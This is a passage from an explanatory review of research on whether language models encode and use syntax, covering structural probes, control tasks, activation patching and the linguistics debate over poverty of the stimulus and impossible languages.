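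A more ambitious kind of probe looks for a whole sentence's parse tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) applied one to BERT and to ELMo, a 2018 model built on LSTMs. Both models had learned from plain text, without parse trees. A blog post about the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its parse tree, "chef" is linked directly to "was", while "store" is four links from "was", through "to", "ran" and "chef". The tree therefore shows that the chef had no food, even though the sentence contains the words "the store was out of food" in that order.

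Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was that distances between a model's lists of numbers match distances in the tree, once the probe has picked out the part of each list that concerns syntax. The probe computes

squared distance between words u and v = ‖B(h_u − h_v)‖²

where h_u and h_v are the model's lists for the two words, and B is a grid of numbers that selects and combines parts of the lists. Training adjusts B until the squared distances come as close as possible to the number of links between each pair of words. The training data were about 40,000 newspaper sentences with known parse trees.

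Here is how the probe might do on "Keys to cabinets rust", with invented distances:

| Pair of words | Links in the correct tree | Probe's squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| keys, to | 1 | 0.9 |
| to, cabinets | 1 | 1.1 |
| keys, rust | 1 | 1.3 |
| keys, cabinets | 2 | 1.9 |
| to, rust | 2 | 2.2 |
| cabinets, rust | 3 | 2.4 |

To score the probe, the researchers link all the words so that the total distance is as small as possible, then count how many of those links are in the correct tree. In this example, the first three pairs connect all four words, so the probe scores three out of three. If the probe had put "cabinets" and "rust" only 1.2 apart, that link would have replaced the one between "keys" and "rust", and the score would have been two out of three.

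On newspaper sentences outside its training data, the probe found 82.5 per cent of the links from BERT's internal states and 77.0 per cent from ELMo's. Linking each word to the next one finds 48.9 per cent. When Hewitt and Manning replaced the trained numbers in one layer of ELMo with random ones, the probe found 59.8 per cent. The trained models' states therefore contain much more information about sentence structure than word order alone provides. The information was also compact, since the probe did no better with more than 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 1,024 in the larger BERT. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses this design, also with 64 dimensions.

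The blog post reports an informal test of agreement. The probe still put a singular subject and its verb close together as more plural nouns came between them. It did much the same when the verb was wrongly plural, so BERT was probably not just linking the verb to a noun of the same number.

A low probe score is weaker evidence than a high one because, as the post explains, a probe tests only whether a model encodes a property in a form that the probe can extract. A model might encode a tree in a more complicated way that this kind of probe would miss.

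### Is the knowledge in the model or in the probe?

A high probe score can also mislead, because the probe itself learns from labelled examples. A model's internal states preserve much information about the words in a sentence, so a powerful enough probe could learn to predict part of speech or sentence structure from them even if the model had never computed either. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much the probe contributes.

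They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Ran" might be a plural noun in every sentence, for example, and "store" an adverb. The labels come from the same set as the real parts of speech, but they have nothing to do with grammar, so the model cannot have learned them. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Researchers call this a control task. They then calculate the probe's selectivity:

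selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of its input numbers, with probes that are small neural networks. Each probe had to identify words' parts of speech from ELMo's first layer. The figures are percentages, except selectivity, which is in percentage points.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
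|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes identify parts of speech equally well, but the large network could also memorise nearly 93 per cent of the arbitrary labels. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy on parts of speech is poor evidence that ELMo encodes them, because most words usually keep the same part of speech from one sentence to the next, and a probe could score well by memorising each word's usual one. The linear probe's score is better evidence, although that probe also memorised many of the arbitrary labels.

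Control tasks can also change the result of a comparison. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, at 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity was lower on the first layer, at 26.0 points against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

The problem is worse for sentence structure. In another experiment, probes had to identify the word that each word depends on. The control task randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A neural network with 1,000 hidden units got 92.3 per cent of the real links right and 93.0 per cent of the random ones. A simpler probe got 89.0 and 82.4 per cent, a selectivity of 6.6 points. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is also very simple,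 and its poor results on the partly random version of ELMo are evidence that it could not learn to parse sentences by itself.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises selectivity as a measure, questioning the assumption that success on a control task must come entirely from the probe. One probe in the paper scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The objection is reasonable, because a probe must identify a word before it can apply a memorised label, and the information it uses to do so comes from the model.

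Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on models that reason step by step. A probe could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was, so one control gave every state at the same position the same random label.

### Information that a model may not use

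Even if a probe detects something the model has learned, the model may not use it. Similarly, someone might work out your age from your handwriting, although your age plays no part in how you decide what to write. If the information that probes find is what makes models good at grammar, models with more accurate probes should do better on grammar tests.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model. Two measured distances between words, as Hewitt and Manning's did, and the third predicted which word each word depends on. They then applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and checked whether models with more accurate probes also got more BLiMP pairs right.

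They found no clear relationship between probe accuracy and BLiMP scores. The structural probe's accuracy explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in scores, and chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about 12 per cent of the time. The third probe showed essentially no relationship.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at each area of grammar separately. They found significant relationships only for agreement between reflexives and their nouns, and only with two of the three probes. They suspect that these were flukes, because a probe with no connection to syntax produced a similar result. That probe was trained only to estimate how similar two words are in a simple model of word meaning, yet its accuracy predicted how well models did on irregular verb forms.

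The results for individual sentences were similar. To choose the right verb, a model should need the link between the verb and its subject. The researchers took four of BLiMP's hardest sets on agreement and filler-gap dependencies, and checked whether the probe found the crucial link in the sentences that the model got right. In three of the sets, the two results matched only 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models, about what one would expect by chance. They also compared the accuracy of the whole tree for pairs that a model got right and pairs that it got wrong. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right.

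This is convincing evidence against using a probe's accuracy to measure how well a model handles grammar, but much weaker evidence that models do not use sentence structure. BLiMP scores depend on string probabilities, which reflect many things besides grammar, and the 32 models' overall scores varied too little to leave much for a probe to explain. All the models might also encode enough structure to get agreement right, in which case small differences in how accurately a probe recovers the trees would not matter. Agarwal and colleagues did not change the models' internal states and observe the effect, so they could not test directly whether any model was using the trees.

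### A probe for grammaticality

Wang and colleagues used a probe to test whether models distinguish ungrammatical sentences from merely improbable ones. The probe was a linear classifier trained to tell original sentences from corrupted copies using the model's internal state at the end of each sentence. The originals were 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and old books, rather than examples from linguists. To corrupt each copy, the researchers inserted one to five random words, deleted one to five words, or shuffled five neighbouring words. For example, "What is his usual food, Nelly?" became "What his, Nelly?"

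The labels are imperfect because deleting a word can leave an acceptable sentence. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge a sample, it accepted about 94 per cent of the originals and 6 per cent of the corrupted copies.

They then tested the probe on BLiMP, on CoLA's labelled single sentences and on SyntaxGym. The table gives the results for two of the six base models they studied. The first row gives the percentage of pairs in which the grammatical sentence got the higher score. The other rows give the AUC, which does not depend on how the sentences are paired. Ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

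| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: probability | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | OLMo-3-7B: probability | OLMo-3-7B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP pairs (%) | 78 | 84–85 | 79–80 | 80–81 |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.74–0.76 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.55–0.60 |

The probe was generally better than string probability at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, though only slightly for OLMo on BLiMP's pairs and on SyntaxGym. With Llama-3.1-8B, it got 94 per cent of BLiMP's subject–verb agreement pairs right, against 82 per cent for probability, but it did worse on ellipsis, with 78 per cent against 86.

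A probe that scored well only because corrupted sentences are improbable should also be good at detecting strange but grammatical sentences. So Wang and colleagues tried pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical but one describes a more plausible event. String probability did substantially better than the probe on these pairs. The probe's scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with string probability, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31 on BLiMP across the six models. Adding string probability as an input to the probe did not consistently improve it.

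The probe, trained on English, also worked to some extent in other languages. For Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model from Google, the AUC on Swedish sentences was 0.83 with the probe and 0.66 with string probability. String probability was better on Dutch minimal pairs, with 86 per cent against the probe's 84.

Katzir claims that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. That is true of their training, which never marks a sentence as ungrammatical, but these results are good evidence that the models learn the distinction anyway. The knowledge is unlikely to come from the probe itself, which was trained only on crude errors such as missing and shuffled words and could not have learned the subtler rules in BLiMP from them. Li and Kim reached a similar conclusion with a probe built from linguists' examples.

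The distinction is far from sharp, however, since an AUC of 0.76 means that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one about three times in four. The researchers also did not show that the models use this information when they generate text. A defender of a weaker version of Katzir's claim could therefore say that a model contains clues to grammaticality without having any notion of it. To answer this objection, researchers need to find out what effect the information has inside the model.

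### Changing an internal state

Causal interventions can show whether a model uses some piece of information. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used them to study subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. The study compared pairs of sentence beginnings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager". The next word should be "has" after the first and "have" after the second.

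Their main method, activation patching, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the plural version and record how strongly it prefers "have" to "has".
2. Run it on the plural version again, but replace one internal state with the corresponding state from the singular version.
3. Measure how far the model's preference has shifted towards "has".

If replacing a state shifts the preference, that state carries information about number that the model uses. The researchers repeated this for every word and layer, which let them follow the information through the model.

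In the early layers, the verb the model produced depended on its state at the subject noun. Replacing that state made the model switch to the verb that matched the new number. Around layer 13, the information about number moved to the last word before the verb, mostly through one attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. A single neuron in the same layer then had a large effect on the verb. Positive values of this neuron made plural verbs such as "are" and "were" more probable, and negative values favoured singular ones such as "is" and "has".

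The attention head's output varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction using English sentences and used it to change the model's predictions in Spanish. Adding it to the head's output after a singular Spanish subject made the model switch to a plural verb, and subtracting it after a plural subject made the model switch to a singular verb. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same, so the change did not simply disrupt the model.

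This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give. It shows that Gemma 2B represents whether the subject is singular or plural, uses this to choose the verb, and shares the representation between English and Spanish. Two other Gemma models have a similar attention head, although in one of them the English direction completely reversed the Spanish verb only for plural subjects. The study did not test models from other families.

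The experiment also doesn't show how the model identifies the subject. The sentences all followed one pattern, so a model that matched the verb to the first noun could have had the same attention head and neuron. To rule this out, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment on sentences whose subject is not the first noun. Even a complete account of how a model handles agreement would not show whether its method matches what a linguistic theory says about people.

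Changing a model's internal states does not always affect its output as predicted. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Tucker, Qian and Levy used probes to decide what to change. The predicted effects sometimes appeared, but not consistently across models or probes.

### Do different rules share the same parts?

If a model has learned agreement as a general rule, we might expect it to use some of the same components for "these casseroles disgust", "that chair" and "many girls insulted themselves". In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues looked for this overlap in seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they found the 1 per cent of units (individual numbers in the model's internal states) whose size differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical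 sentences.

These units were consistent. When the researchers split a set in half and searched each half separately, 63 to 95 per cent of the units they found were the same, depending on the set. When they randomly labelled half of the grammatical sentences as "ungrammatical" and repeated the search, the overlap was about 1 per cent.

To test whether the units mattered, the researchers set them to zero and ran the models on sentence pairs not used in the search. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 points when they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen units. The drop ranged from 20.91 points for Google's Gemma-3-4B to 0.76 for a model from DeepSeek. So the units clearly matter in some of the models, but there is little evidence that they do in others.

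On average, a set about one kind of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent of its units with sets about the other kinds, but only 6 to 8 per cent with sets about other areas of grammar. Most of BLiMP's other categories, such as ellipsis and quantifiers, showed much less sign of grouping in this way. No unit was important for all 67 sets.

The researchers also checked whether the shared units were responding to meaning. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others that kept the sentences grammatical, and looked for the units that responded most to the change. These had a 13.33 per cent overlap with the agreement units, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units respond mainly to syntax. However, this is not far below the 15 to 23 per cent overlap between kinds of agreement, so some of the shared units may just respond to a change of word. The researchers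 describe their analyses as mostly correlational. They removed the units for one set at a time, and did not test whether agreement depended on the shared units in particular.

The search was repeated in other languages using the Gemma model. About 10 per cent of the units involved in Russian agreement were also involved in English agreement, compared with about 2 per cent of those involved in Chinese agreement. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more of the units involved in subject–verb agreement.

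In an earlier study of BERT and RoBERTa, *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) estimated how much each of a model's 144 attention heads contributed to judging sentences from each BLiMP set, and grouped the sets by which heads they relied on. Most groups made linguistic sense, and some covered phenomena other than agreement, with one made up largely of negative polarity items and another of islands. But the polarity group also included a set about irregular past participles, which has no obvious connection to polarity. The researchers had first trained the models further on BLiMP sentences, and both models fill in missing words, so the results are not directly comparable with those of Kryvosheieva and colleagues.

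Filler-gap dependencies offer another test, because linguists have long argued that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share one underlying relation between a displaced phrase and its gap. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025), Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald used causal interventions to test for this and found mechanisms that the constructions have in common. This result need not conflict with the finding that few categories other than agreement share units, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues looked only at individual units and acknowledge that their method could miss a representation spread across many of them.

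### What the published studies add up to

Graichen and colleagues counted how often studies of Transformers found grammatical knowledge inside the models. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85 per cent recovered syntactic information. Among 140 papers on models' internal mechanisms, 79 per cent reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Probes usually worked best on the middle layers.

These percentages probably overstate how often such a search succeeds, because researchers are more likely to publish positive results. The 147 studies include about 125 successes and 22 that failed or gave mixed results. If every successful study was published, but three more went unpublished for each of those 22, there would be 88 unsuccessful or mixed studies in total and the success rate would be 59 per cent instead of 85. Nobody knows the real number of missing studies. Graichen and colleagues accept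 that publication bias may have inflated the figures, but still conclude that the models encode a non-trivial amount of syntax. That seems right, since even a much lower success rate would be hard to explain if the models encoded none.

The reviewers also found that probes succeed about equally often in every area of grammar, but models' scores on grammar tests vary widely between areas. They take this as further support for Agarwal and colleagues' view that a successful probe does not reliably show how well a model represents or uses syntax. Researchers appear to have become more cautious about probes. The number of probing studies of BERT and similar models in the review fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Yonatan Belinkov published an influential critique of the method.

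Only 19 per cent of studies intervened on a model's internal states. The rest only observed them, so most of the evidence that models contain grammatical information can't show that they use it. The studies of mechanisms are also hard to combine, because they use more than 80 methods on different areas of grammar. Graichen and colleagues had to rely on researchers' own judgements of how strong their evidence was, so the figure of 79 per cent partly reflects those researchers' standards.

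## Can a model's scores confirm or refute a linguistic theory?

Some researchers argue that language models have refuted the best-known theory of grammar, while others argue that the models are irrelevant to linguistics no matter how well they score. The two sides disagree less about the benchmark results than about what a linguistic theory has to explain and what a system so unlike a child can show about how children learn.

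### The argument from success

The theory under attack is generative linguistics, the school that Chomsky founded. It holds that children are born with a universal grammar, which guides them as they learn a language. In 2023, Steven Piantadosi argued that language models explain the facts of human language better than anything generative linguists have produced. Arguments of this kind usually have four steps:

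1. Language models have mastered the grammar of English and other languages.
2. Nobody built a grammar into them, so they must have learned it from text.
3. A learner therefore does not need an innate grammar, and theories that say children have one are wrong.
4. The models are the only systems that can learn and use language as people do, so they are better theories of language than the ones linguists have written.

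Futrell and Mahowald think that language models weaken the case for an innate grammar but do not replace linguistic theory. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article in 2026 with commentaries, including one by Ben Ambridge, who studies how children acquire language. Ambridge would uninvent language models if he could, but he calls them an existence proof that a learner can acquire a grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories.

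### Mastery beyond English

Most of the evidence that models have mastered grammar comes from English. In another commentary, Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues describe how models from 2024 handled a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic, in which an adjective must agree with the noun after it rather than the subject before it. Native speakers accepted 99 per cent of the grammatical sentences and 0.3 per cent of the ungrammatical ones. The best model was 57 per cent accurate, and almost all the others scored below chance.

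The pattern is common, so rarity does not explain this failure. The researchers found no exceptions to it in the largest online collection of Icelandic, about 2.6 billion words, and they estimate that children learn it from no more than 20 million. In their reply to the commentators, Futrell and Mahowald accept that models do worse outside English, but say it would be very surprising if a general-purpose learner could learn English but not, even in principle, other languages. That expectation is reasonable but has not yet been confirmed. Newer models may well get the Icelandic sentences right, but only after training on far more Icelandic than a child hears.

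A model can also follow a rule in one construction without following it in general. English speakers reject "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" They also reject "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need" and "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need". Generative linguists explain all three with a single island constraint. Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt report that after extra training on good sentences like "It was syntax that the humans needed", a model learned to reject bad sentences of that type but stopped rejecting bad sentences of the "Syntax is easy" type.

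If a speaker had learned one constraint for all these sentences, practising it in one construction would not make them lose it in another. The result suggests that the model learned the constructions at least partly separately, although researchers using causal interventions have found some shared mechanisms for constructions that look more alike.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Generative linguists' main argument for an innate grammar, the poverty of the stimulus, starts from how little evidence children get. To turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, giving "Can the boy who is singing dance?" A child who had heard only simple questions, such as "Is the boy singing?", could instead guess that the rule is to move whichever auxiliary verb comes first, which would give "Is the boy who singing can dance?" Children do not seem to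 consider this rule seriously, even though simple questions fit both rules, so something in the child must favour the one based on sentence structure.

Futrell and Mahowald accept the argument up to this point, because examples alone cannot pick out a rule and every learner needs some inductive bias. But they deny that this bias has to be a fixed limit on the rules a learner can consider, as a universal grammar is. Statisticians used to think every learner needed such a limit. A model with too few adjustable parameters misses the pattern in its data. If researchers add parameters, the model's errors on new data fall at first, then rise as it becomes nearly able to memorise its training examples.

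In the late 2010s, researchers found that errors often start falling again if they keep adding parameters beyond that point. A very large network could memorise its training data, but training tends to lead it to a fairly simple solution that also works on new data. So a learner can consider almost any rule and still generalise well, as long as it prefers simple ones. If this is right, linguists can no longer argue that children must have a restricted set of possible grammars on the grounds that no learner could do without one.

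Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz call this a false contrast. A network's preference for simple solutions depends on its design and on assumptions about the data, which are also fixed limits. The preference helps only if human languages happen to be simple in the way the network favours. Rawski and Heinz therefore regard the supposedly general bias as another kind of specific bias. Futrell and Mahowald answer that, on this definition, every learner has fixed limits and every bias is specific, so the terms become useless. In their view, the networks are general learners in the ordinary sense because they can learn much besides language.

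They have the stronger argument about terms. But Rawski and Heinz are right that a network's success shows only that its own bias suits language. Children may have the same bias, or they may have a universal grammar or something else.

### Learning from a child's share of text

We can learn little about children from the existence proof if the model needs far more language than a child hears. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) converts training text into years of human experience at 30,000 words a day. GPT-2's training text equals about 730 years, and that of Llama-3.2-3B, a small 2024 model, equals 821,250 years.

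Raw counts somewhat exaggerate how much more language a model receives than a child does. Andrew Lampinen points out that one standard training collection contains the same 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. The copies add about 3.5 million tokens, almost a year of a child's linguistic experience, but teach a model very little.

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed its results and related studies in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. The best model got 81 per cent of BLiMP's pairs right after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. They cite an estimate that children reach adult-like syntax by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

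A score of 86 per cent is close to the 88.6 per cent that individual people get, and higher than the scores of several models trained on trillions of words. So models can learn much of what BLiMP tests from roughly the amount of language a child hears. The high score may be partly due to the winning design, which learns partly by filling in missing words, as such models tend to do well on BLiMP.

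However, BLiMP mostly tests patterns that turn up in any large sample of English, while the poverty of the stimulus concerns patterns that rarely do. PoSH-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, tests these rarer patterns. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words got 65 per cent of the benchmark's pairs right. On pairs about forming questions, similar models did little better than chance, and those trained on 50 million words did no better than those trained on 10 million. The small models in Ahuja and colleagues' experiments often learned the structural rule for questions, but they were trained on artificial text, not on what children hear.

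The training is also less like a child's experience than the word counts suggest. Most of the models go through their text three to ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Only about 19 per cent of the winning 2024 model's text was transcribed speech, and about 10 per cent was speech to children.

The kind of training text seems to make little difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn differently, since a good model of a child should be sensitive to what children hear. The evidence is weak because researchers disagree about how important speech addressed to children is for learning language. In some communities, such as the Tsimane of Bolivia, children hear very little of it.

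They conclude that language models have not refuted the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and that the models' failures do not show that learners need an innate grammar. This seems right for the argument as a whole, but researchers can also test it one construction at a time. For example, Misra and Mahowald's models learned something about the construction in "a beautiful five days" from 100 million words of text that never contained it.

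Building grammar into language models has not yet made them learn as efficiently as children. Futrell and Mahowald note that networks designed to process sentences as trees learn somewhat more than other networks from the same amount of text, but still need far more text than children do.

### Models as stand-ins

Ziv, Katzir and colleagues reject the claim that current language models are themselves good theories of human language, but they consider a more modest use for them. Somebody might propose a theory with less built-in grammar than generative linguistics assumes, but closer to a human mind than a language model is. It could be hard to work out what such a theory predicts a child will learn. Because a language model also lacks a built-in grammar, researchers could use it as a proxy. If the model learned a pattern from a realistic amount of text, a learner of the kind the theory describes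 might learn it too.

One of the patterns they tested is the that-trace effect. English speakers accept "Who did you say loves Sue?" but reject "Who did you say that loves Sue?", although "Who did you say that Sue loves?" is fine. Colin Phillips looked at how often such questions occur in 11,308 utterances addressed to children:

| What the question asks about | Without "that" | With "that" |
|---|---|---|
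| The subject ("Who did you say loves Sue?") | 13 | 0 |
| Something else ("Who did you say Sue loves?") | 159 | 2 |

A child could learn almost nothing from the zero in the table. "That" appears in 2 of the 161 questions in the bottom row, or about 1.2 per cent. If it were just as common in questions about the subject, we would expect about 0.16 examples in 13 such questions. A child would therefore probably hear none whether or not English allowed it there, yet children grow up to reject the sentence.

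The other two patterns involve sentences with two gaps. "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?" is grammatical because the object is missing from both clauses. It becomes ungrammatical if "Ann" fills the second gap. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" is also grammatical, but "… is going to annoy you soon" is not.

Ziv and colleagues tested eight models, including two trained on the equivalent of ten months of human input, one on about a year's worth and one on about nine years' worth. For all three patterns, every model except Llama gave the ungrammatical version the higher probability in the great majority of pairs. They conclude that the models so far do not support a theory with little built-in grammar.

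Ziv and colleagues' tests may be harder than they look, even though a tiny difference in the right direction counts as success, a criterion they call extremely lenient. For the that-trace effect, they compare the probabilities of "loves" and "Sue" after "Who did you say that". Any particular name is improbable in any given position, so a model could learn that "that" makes "loves" less likely and still fail. A better test would check whether adding "that" lowers the probability of "loves" relative to "Sue", much as Futrell and Mahowald compared the same verb after different subjects. The pairs with two gaps also express different messages, so they are not minimal pairs in Hu and colleagues' sense.

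When a model serves as a proxy for a human learner, its failure is weaker evidence than its success, as Warstadt and Bowman argued about models in general. If one model fails to learn the that-trace effect from a child's input, a different learner without a built-in grammar might still learn it. Ziv and colleagues reasonably complain that nobody has specified such a learner. Futrell and Mahowald complain in turn that formal linguists have not produced a working system that learns a language at all.

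### Centre-embedded sentences

The last step of the argument from success treats the models themselves as theories. Katzir's best-known objection uses centre-embedded sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", which people find almost impossible to follow. Since the 1960s, most linguists have attributed this difficulty to people running out of memory, rather than to any limit in English grammar on how deeply clauses can nest.

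The memory explanation accounts for more of the facts. "John ate apple the" sounds wrong, but nested sentences get gradually harder with depth, and they are easier when the innermost subject is a pronoun. A rule banning a third level of nesting would explain neither fact.

According to Ziv and colleagues, current models give no reason to separate competence from performance in this way, because extra time or memory would not change how they behave. If so, the models cannot explain why people find nested sentences difficult but not ungrammatical.

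Results from reasoning models undermine part of this objection. In Madhusudan and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much worse on unlikely events when the sentences were deeply nested, but most of the difficulty disappeared when it reasoned first. Linguists use the same kind of evidence to argue that people have a memory limit.

Nobody has shown that a shortage of memory causes Claude's errors on nested sentences. Linguists can state the rule for nesting clauses and separately describe the limit that stops people from using it. To use Claude as a theory of nested sentences, a researcher would have to extract a similar description of the rule and the limit from the network.

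### Prediction and explanation

The computational linguist Philip Resnik makes a broader objection in his commentary. He argues that a scientific model needs parts that correspond to parts of the thing it models. He asks readers to imagine two aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become excellent conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. Their skill, he argues, would give us no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. Resnik thinks many people make the mistake of inferring from language models' skill that they work like human brains, and he calls this the "argument from amazingness". He has no objection to using the models as tools, for example to estimate how predictable a word is to a reader.

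Futrell and Mahowald expect more similarity than Resnik does, because of research on vision. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that neurons early in the visual system respond to edges. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained only to recognise objects had developed edge detectors in its early layers, while its later layers resembled later stages of visual processing in primates. Futrell and Mahowald argue that a hard problem has few good solutions, so two systems that solve it will probably have something in common, and they think language is such a problem.

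Resnik replies that language consists of several different problems, and that even similar problems can have different solutions. Sharks and dolphins hunt similar prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald respond that dolphin scientists would still learn a great deal from studying sharks. They probably would, but they would learn what hunting requires, not how dolphins do it. Whether the brain solves language as a Transformer does is a separate question, and comparisons with brain activity so far give only weak evidence either way.

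Even if a model predicted every human judgment about language, linguists would still need to explain those judgments. Futrell and Mahowald borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which aliens predict people's movements by calculating the motion of every atom in the body. The aliens could foresee that somebody will walk to a coffee shop without grasping that the person wants coffee. Similarly, we might predict the next verb from a list of a network's parameters, but we would still need the idea of a grammatical subject to understand why that verb comes next. This is their main reason for rejecting the claim that language models replace linguistic theory.

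### Trained on strings

Other linguists go much further than Resnik. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics", because the models calculate probabilities over strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning. Futrell and Mahowald call this kind of reasoning the "String Statistics Strawman". In their reconstruction, critics start from Chomsky's 1957 demonstration that simple word statistics cannot capture grammar, note that language models are statistical systems trained on strings, and conclude that the models cannot capture grammar either.

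The conclusion does not follow, because Chomsky's point holds only for programs that count word sequences. A system trained on strings may learn more than strings, just as children hear a stream of sound and learn more than sounds. A system that works with probabilities can also represent structure. For example, a grammar that builds sentences from subjects and predicates can give each of its rules a probability, and it then assigns every sentence both a tree and a probability.

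This reply shows only that a language model could have grammatical structure. To find out whether one does, researchers have to look at its behaviour and internal states. Studies such as Ferrando and Costa-jussà's show that at least some models represent a subject's number and use it. Bolhuis and colleagues could accept that and still deny that these models build the kind of structures humans do.

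A second argument against the models starts from nearly the opposite premise, that a neural network can learn to imitate any pattern. If so, we learn nothing about language from its success. Futrell and Mahowald compare this to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, which were circles added to circles until they matched the observed path of a planet. Enough circles can match almost any path, so a good match did not show how planets move. They attribute the argument to several critics, including Rawski, who objects that his paper does not say that networks can approximate anything.

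The argument would be strong if networks learned every pattern equally easily. Researchers have tested whether they do.

### Impossible languages

Linguists call a language impossible if it breaks the principles that all human languages seem to follow. Such a language might form questions by reversing the order of the words. In 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumul wrote that programs such as ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If that were true, the models could not help explain why human languages have the forms they do.

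Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in 2024. They altered English text in several ways and trained separate GPT-2 models on the original and on each altered version. In one version, a fixed procedure shuffled the words of every sentence. In another, a verb's marker always came exactly four tokens away from the verb. During training, they measured how well each model predicted new text from its own version. The models learned the original English faster than any altered version.

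Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell find this unconvincing. The altered version of English that was hardest to learn had its words shuffled at random, so it had no word order to learn. The next hardest used a different shuffle for each sentence length, so the model in effect had to learn many languages at once. The models learned several of the other versions almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered version was harder than English.

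Both descriptions can be accurate, because models that learn impossible languages "almost as easily" as real ones still learn them less easily. The results contradict the claim that the models learn both equally well. But a universal grammar is supposed to rule some languages out, which is a much stronger constraint than a small difference in learning speed.

Ziv and colleagues repeated the experiment with English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew. Their alterations included these:

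- Full reversal turns "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" into "Furiously sleep ideas green colourless".
- Partial reversal flips only the words after a random point, as in "Colourless green furiously sleep ideas".
- Switching two words gives "Ideas green colourless sleep furiously".

Altered languages were not consistently harder to learn than real ones, and some were easier than the real language they came from. This makes it difficult to argue that ease of learning for a Transformer explains which languages exist. Ziv and colleagues accept that other influences, such as communicative needs and historical accident, also shape languages, but they found no clear sign that ease of learning does.

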